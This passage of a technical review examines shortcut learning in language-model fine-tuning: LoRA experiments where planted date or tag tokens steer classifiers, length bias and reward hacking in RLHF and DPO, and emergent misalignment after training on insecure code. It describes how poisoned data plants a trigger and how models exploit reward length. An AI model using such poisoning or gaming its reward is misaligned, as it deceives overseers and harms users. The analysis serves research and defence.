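Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, present their work as a study of how someone could manipulate a model. It is also a useful measurement of shortcut learning, because they control exactly how the irrelevant attribute goes with the label. Their main experiments cover five models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, LoRA ranks from 1 to 64, and four datasets: IMDB reviews, financial news, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and Bias in Bios (short biographies labelled by occupation). Each experiment goes as follows:

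1. Choose one class, called the marked class here.
2. Insert an irrelevant token into some or all of that class's training examples. The token is a date, a country name or an HTML tag.
3. Fine-tune the model with LoRA.
4. Test it on clean data and on a "matched" test set with tokens inserted in the same way as in training.

The "light" version adds one token to each altered example, while the "aggressive" version adds a number of tokens equal to 10% of the example's length. A "token" here can be a whole date, such as 2014-09-25. The dates vary, so the shortcut is the presence of any date rather than one particular string.

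Their main score is balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) on the matched test set minus balanced accuracy on the clean one. It differs from worst-group accuracy because neither test set contains the group on which the shortcut fails. The table shows where each group occurs when half of the marked class gets a token in training.

| Group | Training | Matched test | Clean test | Token in every test item |
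|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked class, with token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marked class, no token | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other class, no token | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other class, with token | No | No | No | Yes |

On the matched set, the token always indicates the correct answer, so high accuracy there can be a sign that the model relies on the token. High worst-group accuracy is a sign that the model does not rely on it.

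The last column gives results from a separate test that contains the missing group. Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 64 on data in which every example of one class contained a single date. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews.

| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date marks class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
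| Date marks class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

These counts limit worst-group accuracy. IMDB's standard test set has 12,500 reviews of each class. When the date marked class 0, the model predicted class 1 only 314 times, so it classified at most 314 of the 12,500 class 1 reviews correctly, or 2.5%. When the date marked class 1, the limit for class 0 reviews was 512 of 12,500, or 4.1%. This failure is as severe as any in the original benchmarks, but the training data contained no counterexamples, while Waterbirds has 240.

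### The effect of LoRA rank

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher LoRA rank increases reliance on the token in the light version and reduces it in the aggressive version. The table shows part of the evidence for the aggressive version, with tokens in half of the marked class. Each figure is matched accuracy minus clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
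|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Snowflake (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| IMDB, OpenELM (3 billion) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDB, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CommonSenseQA, Snowflake (22 million) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CommonSenseQA, OpenELM (3 billion) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| CommonSenseQA, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

These differences are a poor measure of reliance because they also depend on how well the model does the task. Let $K$ be the number of classes, $s$ the share of the marked class with the token, and $r$ the model's accuracy on the marked class without the token. The matched and clean sets differ only in the examples that get a token, and accuracy on those can't exceed 100%, so

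$$\text{difference}\le\frac{s(1-r)}{K}$$

A model that always follows the token reaches this limit. On IMDB, with $K=2$ and $s=0.5$, a model that gets 96% of the marked class right without the token can show a difference of at most 1 point, even if it always follows the token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's difference of about 1 point may therefore mean only that it is good at classifying reviews. On CommonSenseQA, where $K=5$, the limit is at most 10 points, and several of the smaller models are at or near it.

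The limit also changes how to interpret the rank results. A difference of 20.1 points on IMDB is possible only if the model classified at most 19% of the marked class correctly without the token. After 500 training steps, the smallest model at rank 1 had barely learned the task. With 30,000 steps, its difference fell to 5.3 points, compared with 4.3 at rank 64. In this case, most of the apparent benefit of a higher rank came from learning the task faster.

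The evidence for the light version is somewhat better. As rank increased, the smallest model's accuracy on clean IMDB reviews stayed mostly flat while its matched accuracy rose sharply, so a change in task skill is a less likely explanation. But the larger Snowflake model didn't follow this trend when the token was a date. Settling the question would require repeating the test at each rank with a token in every review.

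Larger models are not necessarily safe either. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small had a difference of 12.3 points on IMDB. By the same limit, it correctly classified at most about half of the marked class without the token, far below what a model of that size should achieve on film reviews.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require training. For each token $t$, compute the uncertainty about the label $y$ among the examples that contain it:

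$$H(y\mid t)=-\sum_y P(y\mid t)\log_2P(y\mid t)$$

With two classes, this value is 1 if the token is equally common in both and 0 if it occurs in only one. Most common tokens in the original IMDB data have values near 1, so a low value stands out. A tester should treat all dates as one token, since each date may be too rare to notice. Cleaning the text afterwards is less reliable. When other language models paraphrased it, markup usually disappeared, but dates and country names often survived.

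### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The token experiments use only LoRA, so they can't show whether it makes shortcuts worse than full fine-tuning does. Sun and Troitskii compared the two methods on CivilComments, with LoRA ranks from 16 to 256. At low ranks, LoRA sometimes had a smaller gap than full fine-tuning, but also lower accuracy. As rank increased, accuracy approached that of full fine-tuning, and the gap rose to about the same level or above it. This suggests that the limited size of a LoRA update doesn't prevent the model from learning the shortcut. In their IMDB experiment with the marker, full fine-tuning failed about as badly as LoRA did with the dates.

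Even a comparison of ordinary accuracy can depend on the learning rates. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning of an encoder scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. After they tuned both learning rates by the same search, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, with 15 runs of each. Before tuning, full fine-tuning had also done better on new kinds of data, with 69.6% against 63.8% on one set of adversarial prompts, but the learning rate may explain that difference too.

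Models that are equally accurate on the training task can still behave differently elsewhere. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks with each method until the two were about equally accurate. LoRA added large directions to the weight matrices that were unlike any in the pretrained model, which full fine-tuning almost never did. LoRA usually preserved more of the model's original language ability, but with some learning rates and scaling factors it preserved less. They didn't test for shortcuts, so their results are a reason to test both methods on the minority groups, but can't be used to predict which will do better.

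Researchers are also modifying LoRA itself. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) separates features useful for the task from other information and passes on only the useful part. It reports better robustness to spurious correlations than standard LoRA. However, the separation relies on the training labels, and a shortcut that always matches those labels predicts them as well as the real task features do.

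### Small classifiers against a prompted model

A developer can prompt a larger instruction-tuned model to classify text instead of fine-tuning a small classifier. The prompted model can have shortcuts of its own, but it can't learn one from the developer's dataset. Alderete and colleagues trained their classifiers on 29,095 examples from Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts with human safety labels. They compared these classifiers with Ministral 3 8B, which is about twenty times larger and wasn't trained on their data.

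The new datasets were WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, many with disguised harmful requests), ToxicChat (prompts from real users) and OR-Bench (which includes harmless prompts that look harmful). The table shows balanced accuracy in every column except the last, where lower is better.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
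| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Prompted 8B model | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

The prompted model had the lowest accuracy on data like the training set but did far better on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. It flagged 94.7% of the OR-Bench prompts that really were toxic, so it wasn't simply lenient. A stricter threshold for calling a prompt unsafe would not have fixed the classifiers in the table, because they were also worse at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones on all three new datasets.

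A shortcut is a plausible cause of the OR-Bench result. If alarming words usually go with the "unsafe" label in training, harmless prompts with such words are a minority group. But the new datasets also have different sources and definitions of "unsafe", so the test partly measures a shift to a new domain. Repeated prompts had also raised the share of unsafe training examples to 59.1%, which may have contributed. The 8B model's size is another advantage, and it may have seen the test prompts in pretraining. Only a control run could show how much of the failure comes from a correlation in the training data. The small models also lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy when prompts were in capital letters, which is a clearer case of sensitivity to an irrelevant attribute.

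Alderete and colleagues improved results without group labels by changing the training data. They trained the decoder to generate its verdict as a word, followed by a one-sentence reason that the 8B model had written. The reason comes after the verdict, so it can't affect the verdict at test time. With LoRA, accuracy on Aegis 2.0 rose from 78.7% to 82.7%, and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe fell from 66.0% to 29.1%. Replacing the reasons with one fixed sentence brought no gain in accuracy. Reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the accuracy gain, so part of the benefit depends on the reason being specific to the prompt. The version without reasons improved by 1.7 points at a lower learning rate, so the accuracy gain is probably smaller than it looks.

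Anyone who fine-tunes a classifier can easily run a prompted model on the same group test. If the prompted model does worse than the fine-tuned one on average but much better on the minority groups, a shortcut in the fine-tuning data is a likely explanation, and a control run is worth doing.

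## Supervised and preference training of instruction-following models

A model that writes answers can also learn irrelevant patterns, but these are often in the answers rather than the prompt. The evidence comes from one experiment with planted patterns and a larger body of work on people's tendency to approve of longer answers, a pattern found in real data.

### Planted patterns under SFT, DPO and KTO

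Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned three of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built nine datasets: two of arithmetic problems, four of questions about a document and three of writing tasks with constraints. Each dataset had one version with a planted pattern in 10% of the examples and another with the pattern in 90%. They trained every model on every version with SFT, DPO and KTO, which gave 162 models.

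They planted two kinds of pattern. In *feature ambiguity*, correct answers contain something unnecessary that incorrect answers lack, such as particular common words in the solution to an arithmetic problem. In *distributional narrowness*, the training data covers only a small part of the task. In one arithmetic dataset, every correct answer is between 1 and 5. One problem asks how many baseball cards a girl keeps, which is 20, and then tells the model to divide by 20, so the correct answer is 1. A model trained on such problems might learn to guess small numbers.

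The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% of examples carrying the pattern and then with 90%.

| Task | Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Correct answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Arithmetic | Correct answers are between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
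| Document | Correct answers contain a particular word | 46.6%, 46.9% | 30.5%, 30.7% | 31.1%, 30.6% |
| Document | Correct answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Document | The answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Document | The correct answer is "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |
| Writing | Correct answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5%, 32.9% | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% |
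| Writing | Word limit, with a special word ending each sentence | 0.0%, 0.0% | 3.9%, 4.2% | 0.1%, 0.2% |
| Writing | Banned word, with a special word ending each sentence | 0.0%, 0.0% | 11.9%, 13.3% | 0.2%, 0.6% |

DPO and KTO did much better than SFT in arithmetic. SFT did better in most of the document tasks, where Shuieh and colleagues report typical scores of 40% to 48% for SFT and 30% to 34% for the preference methods. They suggest that the preference methods teach a model to tell good arithmetic steps from bad ones by comparing correct with incorrect answers, while SFT teaches it to use the document by having it reproduce whole answers.

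The planted patterns don't seem to explain these differences. In arithmetic, SFT trailed DPO by about 22 points whether the common words marked 10% or 90% of the examples. If SFT did worse because it was more easily misled by those words, the gap should have been larger at 90%.

A simpler explanation is that SFT changed the models more. It made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one at 0.000005. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, so one pass in batches of 512 would be only about 15 updates. DPO and KTO may therefore have left the original models' arithmetic largely intact, while SFT taught them to imitate the example solutions. Scores from before fine-tuning would test this, but the results table doesn't include them.

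More contamination had mixed effects. In the three datasets where correct answers contained certain words or a date, no method's average fell by more than 1 point. The arithmetic scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test problems and a standard error of about 2 points for each model, so drops this small could easily be chance. SFT improved by 10.5 points when most correct answers were between 1 and 5.

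The largest drop was in the "no answer" dataset, where SFT fell from 46.5% to 10.8%. Presumably the models learned to say that the document had no answer. This is closer to class imbalance than to a spurious correlation, because one answer dominates the training set regardless of the question. SFT also lost 12 points when the answers came late in the passage. DPO's average never fell by more than about 3 points, so SFT's higher scores on document questions don't show that it resists contamination better.

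Two of the writing tasks were too hard for most of the models to show any effect. The one clear exception was the smallest model trained by DPO, which scored 34% and 32% on the task with a banned word. The 70-billion-parameter model scored almost zero on that task.

### What the planted patterns can't settle

Given the same dataset, SFT uses only the correct answers, while the preference methods DPO and KTO also use the incorrect ones. A model trained with SFT can therefore learn to include dates, but it needs DPO or KTO to learn that dates distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of either effect, because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct.

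None of the 162 models is a control, so the comparison shows only the effect of making a pattern more common. Most of the patterns are in the answers, so group scores can't be calculated for them. The passage dataset is an exception because a tester knows where each answer is. Accuracy on questions whose answers appear early in the passage would have shown whether the models had stopped using that part of the text, but the study reports only overall accuracy.

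The date pattern may also be more relevant to the task than intended. In the one example that Shuieh and colleagues print, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his debut, and the answer is a date. A model that learned to answer such questions with dates would have learned part of the task.

The study, which Shuieh and colleagues presented at a 2025 ICLR workshop, covers a single model family. It is reasonable evidence that heavy contamination doesn't always lower accuracy, but weak evidence for choosing DPO over SFT to avoid shortcuts.

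### Length and approval in real preference data

Length is the best-studied pattern in real preference data. Much of the evidence concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a *reward model* on preference pairs to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the length pattern by counting how often the longer answer was the preferred one in three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, which contains upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which contains preferences generated by a language model. They then trained reward models and language models on each dataset, starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

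| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

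Length is only weakly correlated with preference in the data. Always picking the longer answer on WebGPT is right only 55.7% of the time, while judging by background is right for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Yet the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found that the pairs a reward model learned easily were mostly those where the longer answer won, and the pairs it confidently got wrong were mostly those where the shorter answer won. For most other pairs, the score difference stayed near zero throughout training. A weak correlation can therefore have a large effect if the real task is hard to learn, which fits the explanation of shortcuts in image classifiers.

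To see how much of RLHF's benefit came from length, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of answer $y$ and $L$ is a target length. Language-model judges compared the results with answers from the original model. They preferred the answers trained on length alone 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues simply took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

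*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and also found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that scores rose with length.

### How DPO learns to write longer answers

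This problem also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average. On the conversations, this happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

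They traced the problem to DPO's *implicit reward*, the score that a trained model in effect gives an answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. This score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on answers the trained models wrote.

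This is a serious problem for anyone testing preference-trained models. A tester who checked the implicit reward only on held-out preference pairs could wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on length, because the dependence appears on answers much longer than those in the dataset. The tester also has to measure what the model writes.

### Whether length is a spurious attribute

Length is less clearly irrelevant to a response's quality than the background is to a bird's species. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value detail, which takes more words, and sometimes ask for long answers. By the causal definition used earlier, length is spurious when the extra words are padding but not when they add an explanation the reader needs. A correction that removed every link between length and reward would therefore remove some information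 about quality.

A reward model chooses between two given answers, so its task has a fixed set of labels. Testers can therefore still sort preference pairs into useful groups, such as pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and measure accuracy on each. A reward model that favors longer answers too much will do well on the first group and badly on the second.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, effectively report a minority-group score for five reward models. They used user votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and collected pairs in which the voter's choice conflicts with the usual stylistic preferences. Accuracy on these pairs was 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7%, so four of the five models did worse than guessing. Some of the votes are probably careless, and selecting pairs this way will tend to pick out those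 votes. That may explain part of the low scores, but hardly a score of 20%.

### What length corrections achieve

The simplest correction for length bias is a version of subsampling. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT and Stack, this brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the reward model stops using length.

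Balancing also lowered the reward models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Some of that loss is expected if the evaluation pairs kept the original pattern, because length would still help predict which answer was preferred. In RLHF, balancing shortened answers on Stack from 257 to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time, but on RLCD the judges preferred the balanced version only 44% of the time.

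Another of their corrections makes length less useful by adding pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing the reward models' accuracy. But RLHF with these reward models still produced longer answers than the original model did, and on RLCD the answers were longer than after ordinary RLHF.

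For DPO, Park and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. The extra term has an effect similar to upweighting a minority group. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, when the model equals its reference, a pair that the longer answer won has a weight of 0.27 in the update, and a pair that the shorter answer won has 0.73. Without the correction, both would have 0.5.

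The correction made answers much shorter. With all other settings the same, it caused no statistically significant change in quality as judged by GPT-4. Compared with ordinary DPO models with answers of similar length, the corrected models' win rates were almost 20% higher on the conversations and almost 15% higher on the summaries. To get answers that short from ordinary DPO, Park and colleagues had to keep the model closer to its reference, which also limited how much it could improve. The method needs a formula for the unwanted attribute, and flattery has no obvious formula as length does.

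*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the probability of an answer so that extra length counts for less. It reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. Like Park and colleagues' result, this suggests that much of the added length wasn't improving the answers.

### Newer reward models can overcorrect

Later work shows that lowering the reward for long answers isn't enough to establish that a correction works. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added a causal penalty to reward-model training and found that stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. The preference for length fell, but this would also happen if the model had started to penalize length.

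Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several newer reward models do exactly this. They tested five models, including one that led a major leaderboard, as follows:

1. For each GSM8K arithmetic problem, collect a correct answer and an incorrect answer of similar length. These averaged 171 and 184 words.
2. Have a language model rewrite the correct answer to make it wordier. The rewritten answers averaged 477 words.
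3. Measure how often the reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one, first with the short correct answer and then with the long one.

Correctness should decide both comparisons, so a gap in accuracy is a sign that length affects the score. All five models had a significant gap. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized wordy answers and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. If the rewriting introduced mistakes, some of the penalty would be deserved, but the test is still better than a plain correlation because it holds answer quality roughly fixed.

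Fein and colleagues correct the gap without retraining. They find a direction $p$ in the model's internal features that separates long correct answers from short ones, then remove that direction before the last layer computes the reward. If the last layer has weights $w$ and receives features $h$, and $p$ has length 1, the main term of the new reward is

$$w^\top\big(h-(p^\top h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

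The right-hand side shows that removing the direction from the features is the same as editing a linear last layer, so the method is related to last-layer retraining. It reduced the length gaps without lowering accuracy on the short answers. It also helped with hedging. Before the correction, adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method worked much less well for flattery and for a reward model's preference for the style of particular language models, so some patterns probably can't be removed as a single direction.

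Liu and colleagues edit the last layer directly and choose which attributes to correct for each new dataset, without needing preference labels for it. On the Chatbot Arena pairs where style and preference conflict, their method raised average accuracy by 18 points, while retraining with RRM raised it by less than 5. The edited models still averaged only about 51%, which is close to guessing.

Improving a model on these pairs could also make it worse on pairs where style and preference agree. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much each edit may reduce accuracy on validation data. When they used an edited reward model to train language models, a separate judge found that the answers had less unnecessary length and flattery and were of about the same quality.

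A tester could check many attributes besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Several of these attributes are correlated (longer answers usually have more paragraphs, for example), so correcting for one could leave a model relying on another.

### Worst-group training for preferences

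Length corrections borrow from reweighting and last-layer retraining. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead adapted group DRO's objective to preference training:

$$\min_\pi\max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $D_g$ is the set of preference pairs from group $g$. As in group DRO, the weight of a group rises when its loss is high. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but that abbreviation now usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.

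The groups here are populations of people who may prefer different answers. Like ERM, ordinary DPO can fit a large population well and a small one badly. Ramesh and colleagues add the population's name to each prompt, so the model can give different answers to different populations.

They first tested the method on artificial preferences from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its group's size did nearly as well. The new method's advantage was larger when one group was also harder to learn. This agrees with the results for classifiers, where fixed weights can compensate for a group's size but not for its difficulty. But in some of the artificial tests, a version of the method based on a different preference loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), overfitted and chose worse answers than plain IPO.

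To test the method on real opinions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country and question, they used the most common answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. The worst-group version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst country than plain IPO did, and its losses varied less across countries.

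The evidence is limited because the test sets are small. Each country had 309 to 712 questions, and only a tenth were for testing. With 31 to 71 test questions per country, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. Repeating the training with five seeds, as Ramesh and colleagues did, doesn't remove that error if the test questions stay the same.

The worst groups also weren't the rarest. If the numbering in the results follows the paper's order of countries, the model did worst on Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Ramesh and colleagues say this is because the original model was already weaker on those two groups. They note that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

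This problem differs from spurious correlation, even though the objective is the same. A model should ignore the background in Waterbirds, but it needs the country in the survey data to predict what people there think. Better accuracy for the worst country is therefore no evidence that the method stops a model from using an irrelevant attribute.

The objective could be used for that purpose if pairs were grouped by whether the longer or shorter answer won. Ramesh and colleagues suggest tasks and topics as other possible groups, but they tested only populations. Grouping by length would have two likely weaknesses. The method would give more weight to the group with the higher loss, which could be the one with more careless votes. It would also equalize losses only on pairs in the dataset, and Park and colleagues found that DPO depended most strongly on length in the much longer answers that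 the trained model wrote.

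## When every training example carries the unwanted trait

Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the bird and the background don't match. Upweighting, group DRO and the other group-based remedies give examples like these more influence. A fine-tuning dataset may contain no such examples, because text from one source can have the same tone, political slant or bad habit throughout.

### Empty minority groups

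Minority groups are empty if the attribute varies but always matches the label. In the film example, this happens when genre matches the verdict in all 1,000 reviews. The single-token experiments had the same design, since the date appeared in only one class.

The attribute can also have the same value in every example. Suppose a magazine fine-tunes a model to write reviews, and all its sample reviews are sarcastic. In that dataset, sarcasm isn't correlated with anything, because it never varies. A correlation appears only when the dataset is compared with other text, where many reviews are sincere. The model could learn to be sarcastic in reviews or to be sarcastic about everything, and both fit the training data equally well.

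Upweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $n/n_g$, which is undefined for an empty group, and there is no example to multiply anyway. Group DRO can only compare groups that have examples. In the film dataset these are the same as the two classes, so the method can do no more than balance the classes. In the sarcastic dataset there is only one group, so

$$\max_g\bar\ell_g(\theta)=\bar\ell(\theta)$$

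and group DRO is identical to ERM. Just Train Twice has nothing to work with either, because a model that relies fully on genre makes no mistakes on the training reviews.

No cleverer weighting would help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain why by defining the set of classifiers that do almost perfectly on a data distribution $p$:

$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\mathcal L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

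Here $\mathcal F$ contains every classifier under consideration, $\mathcal L_p(f)$ is the expected loss of classifier $f$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If genre always matches the verdict, the set above includes both a classifier that uses the opinions and one that uses only the genre. The two make nearly identical predictions on any data from the same source, so a held-out validation set from that source can't distinguish them, and choosing between them requires other information.

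Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, gets this information from unlabelled data in which the correlation is broken:

1. Train a network with two output layers, or "heads", so that both classify the labelled data correctly.
2. At the same time, make the two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data as close to statistically independent as possible.
3. Label a few of the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

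When trained on Waterbirds without its 240 mismatched images, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained models. ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO trailed DivDis by up to 35 points on this dataset and similar versions of CelebA and MultiNLI, and sometimes did worse than random guessing. For Waterbirds, its unlabelled images came from the balanced validation set, so they included many birds on mismatched backgrounds. DivDis needs very few labels (16 by default), but it still needs examples from the missing groups.

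### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case in language models is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes, unasked and without a warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results, though the training data contained nothing of the kind.

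*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't arise in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user requests for teaching purposes. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough to produce the effect, even when the code is insecure.

The unwanted trait here is something like a willingness to harm the user, and every example appears to have it. We can't give more weight to examples of insecure code written in good faith, because the original dataset has none.

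### The argument that data collection creates the correlation

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is a form of shortcut learning. The purpose for which someone assembles a dataset determines both the task in the examples and the *persona*, or character, that they express. According to the paper, the instructions for generating the insecure code asked for hidden, subtle vulnerabilities, as if from someone concealing malicious intent. The purpose is then a common cause of the task and the persona, so the two occur together in the data although neither requires the other.

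To explain why the behaviour spreads, they treat the model's answers as a mixture over personas:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $p$ a persona. A pretrained model usually matches the persona to the prompt, for instance by answering a child's question in a teacher's voice. If every training example expresses a malicious persona, fine-tuning makes that persona more probable for all prompts, including those that have nothing to do with code.

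The educational control fits this account, but it is weaker evidence than Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a change in how the data was generated, while Dubiński and colleagues describe it as a change to the users' requests. If the code stayed the same, the new requests changed whether it looked like a betrayal of the user. The curator's purpose can only affect the model through the text, so the request and the answer must convey the persona together.

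Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then ask where the persona is in the fine-tuned weights. They split each example's gradient (which determines how training on that example changes the weights) into a persona part and a task part. They make three assumptions:

- The persona part has the same direction for every example and differs only in size.
- The task part is spread over many directions, because a complex task has many subtopics.
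- The persona part is much larger than the task part, because the pretrained model doesn't expect this persona to go with this task.

Let $\Delta W$ be the change that LoRA makes to one weight matrix, and let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be its top singular vectors, which describe the largest part of that change. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ describe the persona part, the assumptions imply that

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}-\text{noise}$$

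where $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is the size of the average task gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ is the average size of the persona gradient, and $r_T$ is the number of directions the task is spread over. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 on the left means a perfect match. If the persona gradient is twice as large as the task gradient and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, ignoring noise. If the gradients are equal and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

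The first assumption has the best support. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction neutralized emergent misalignment in several fine-tuned models. In their own two smaller experiments, the largest direction accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance in the LoRA update. But a dominant direction isn't necessarily a persona. A task that required one large, uniform change, such as always answering in a new format, could also produce a dominant direction. For the third assumption, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and the educational control, but no direct measurement.

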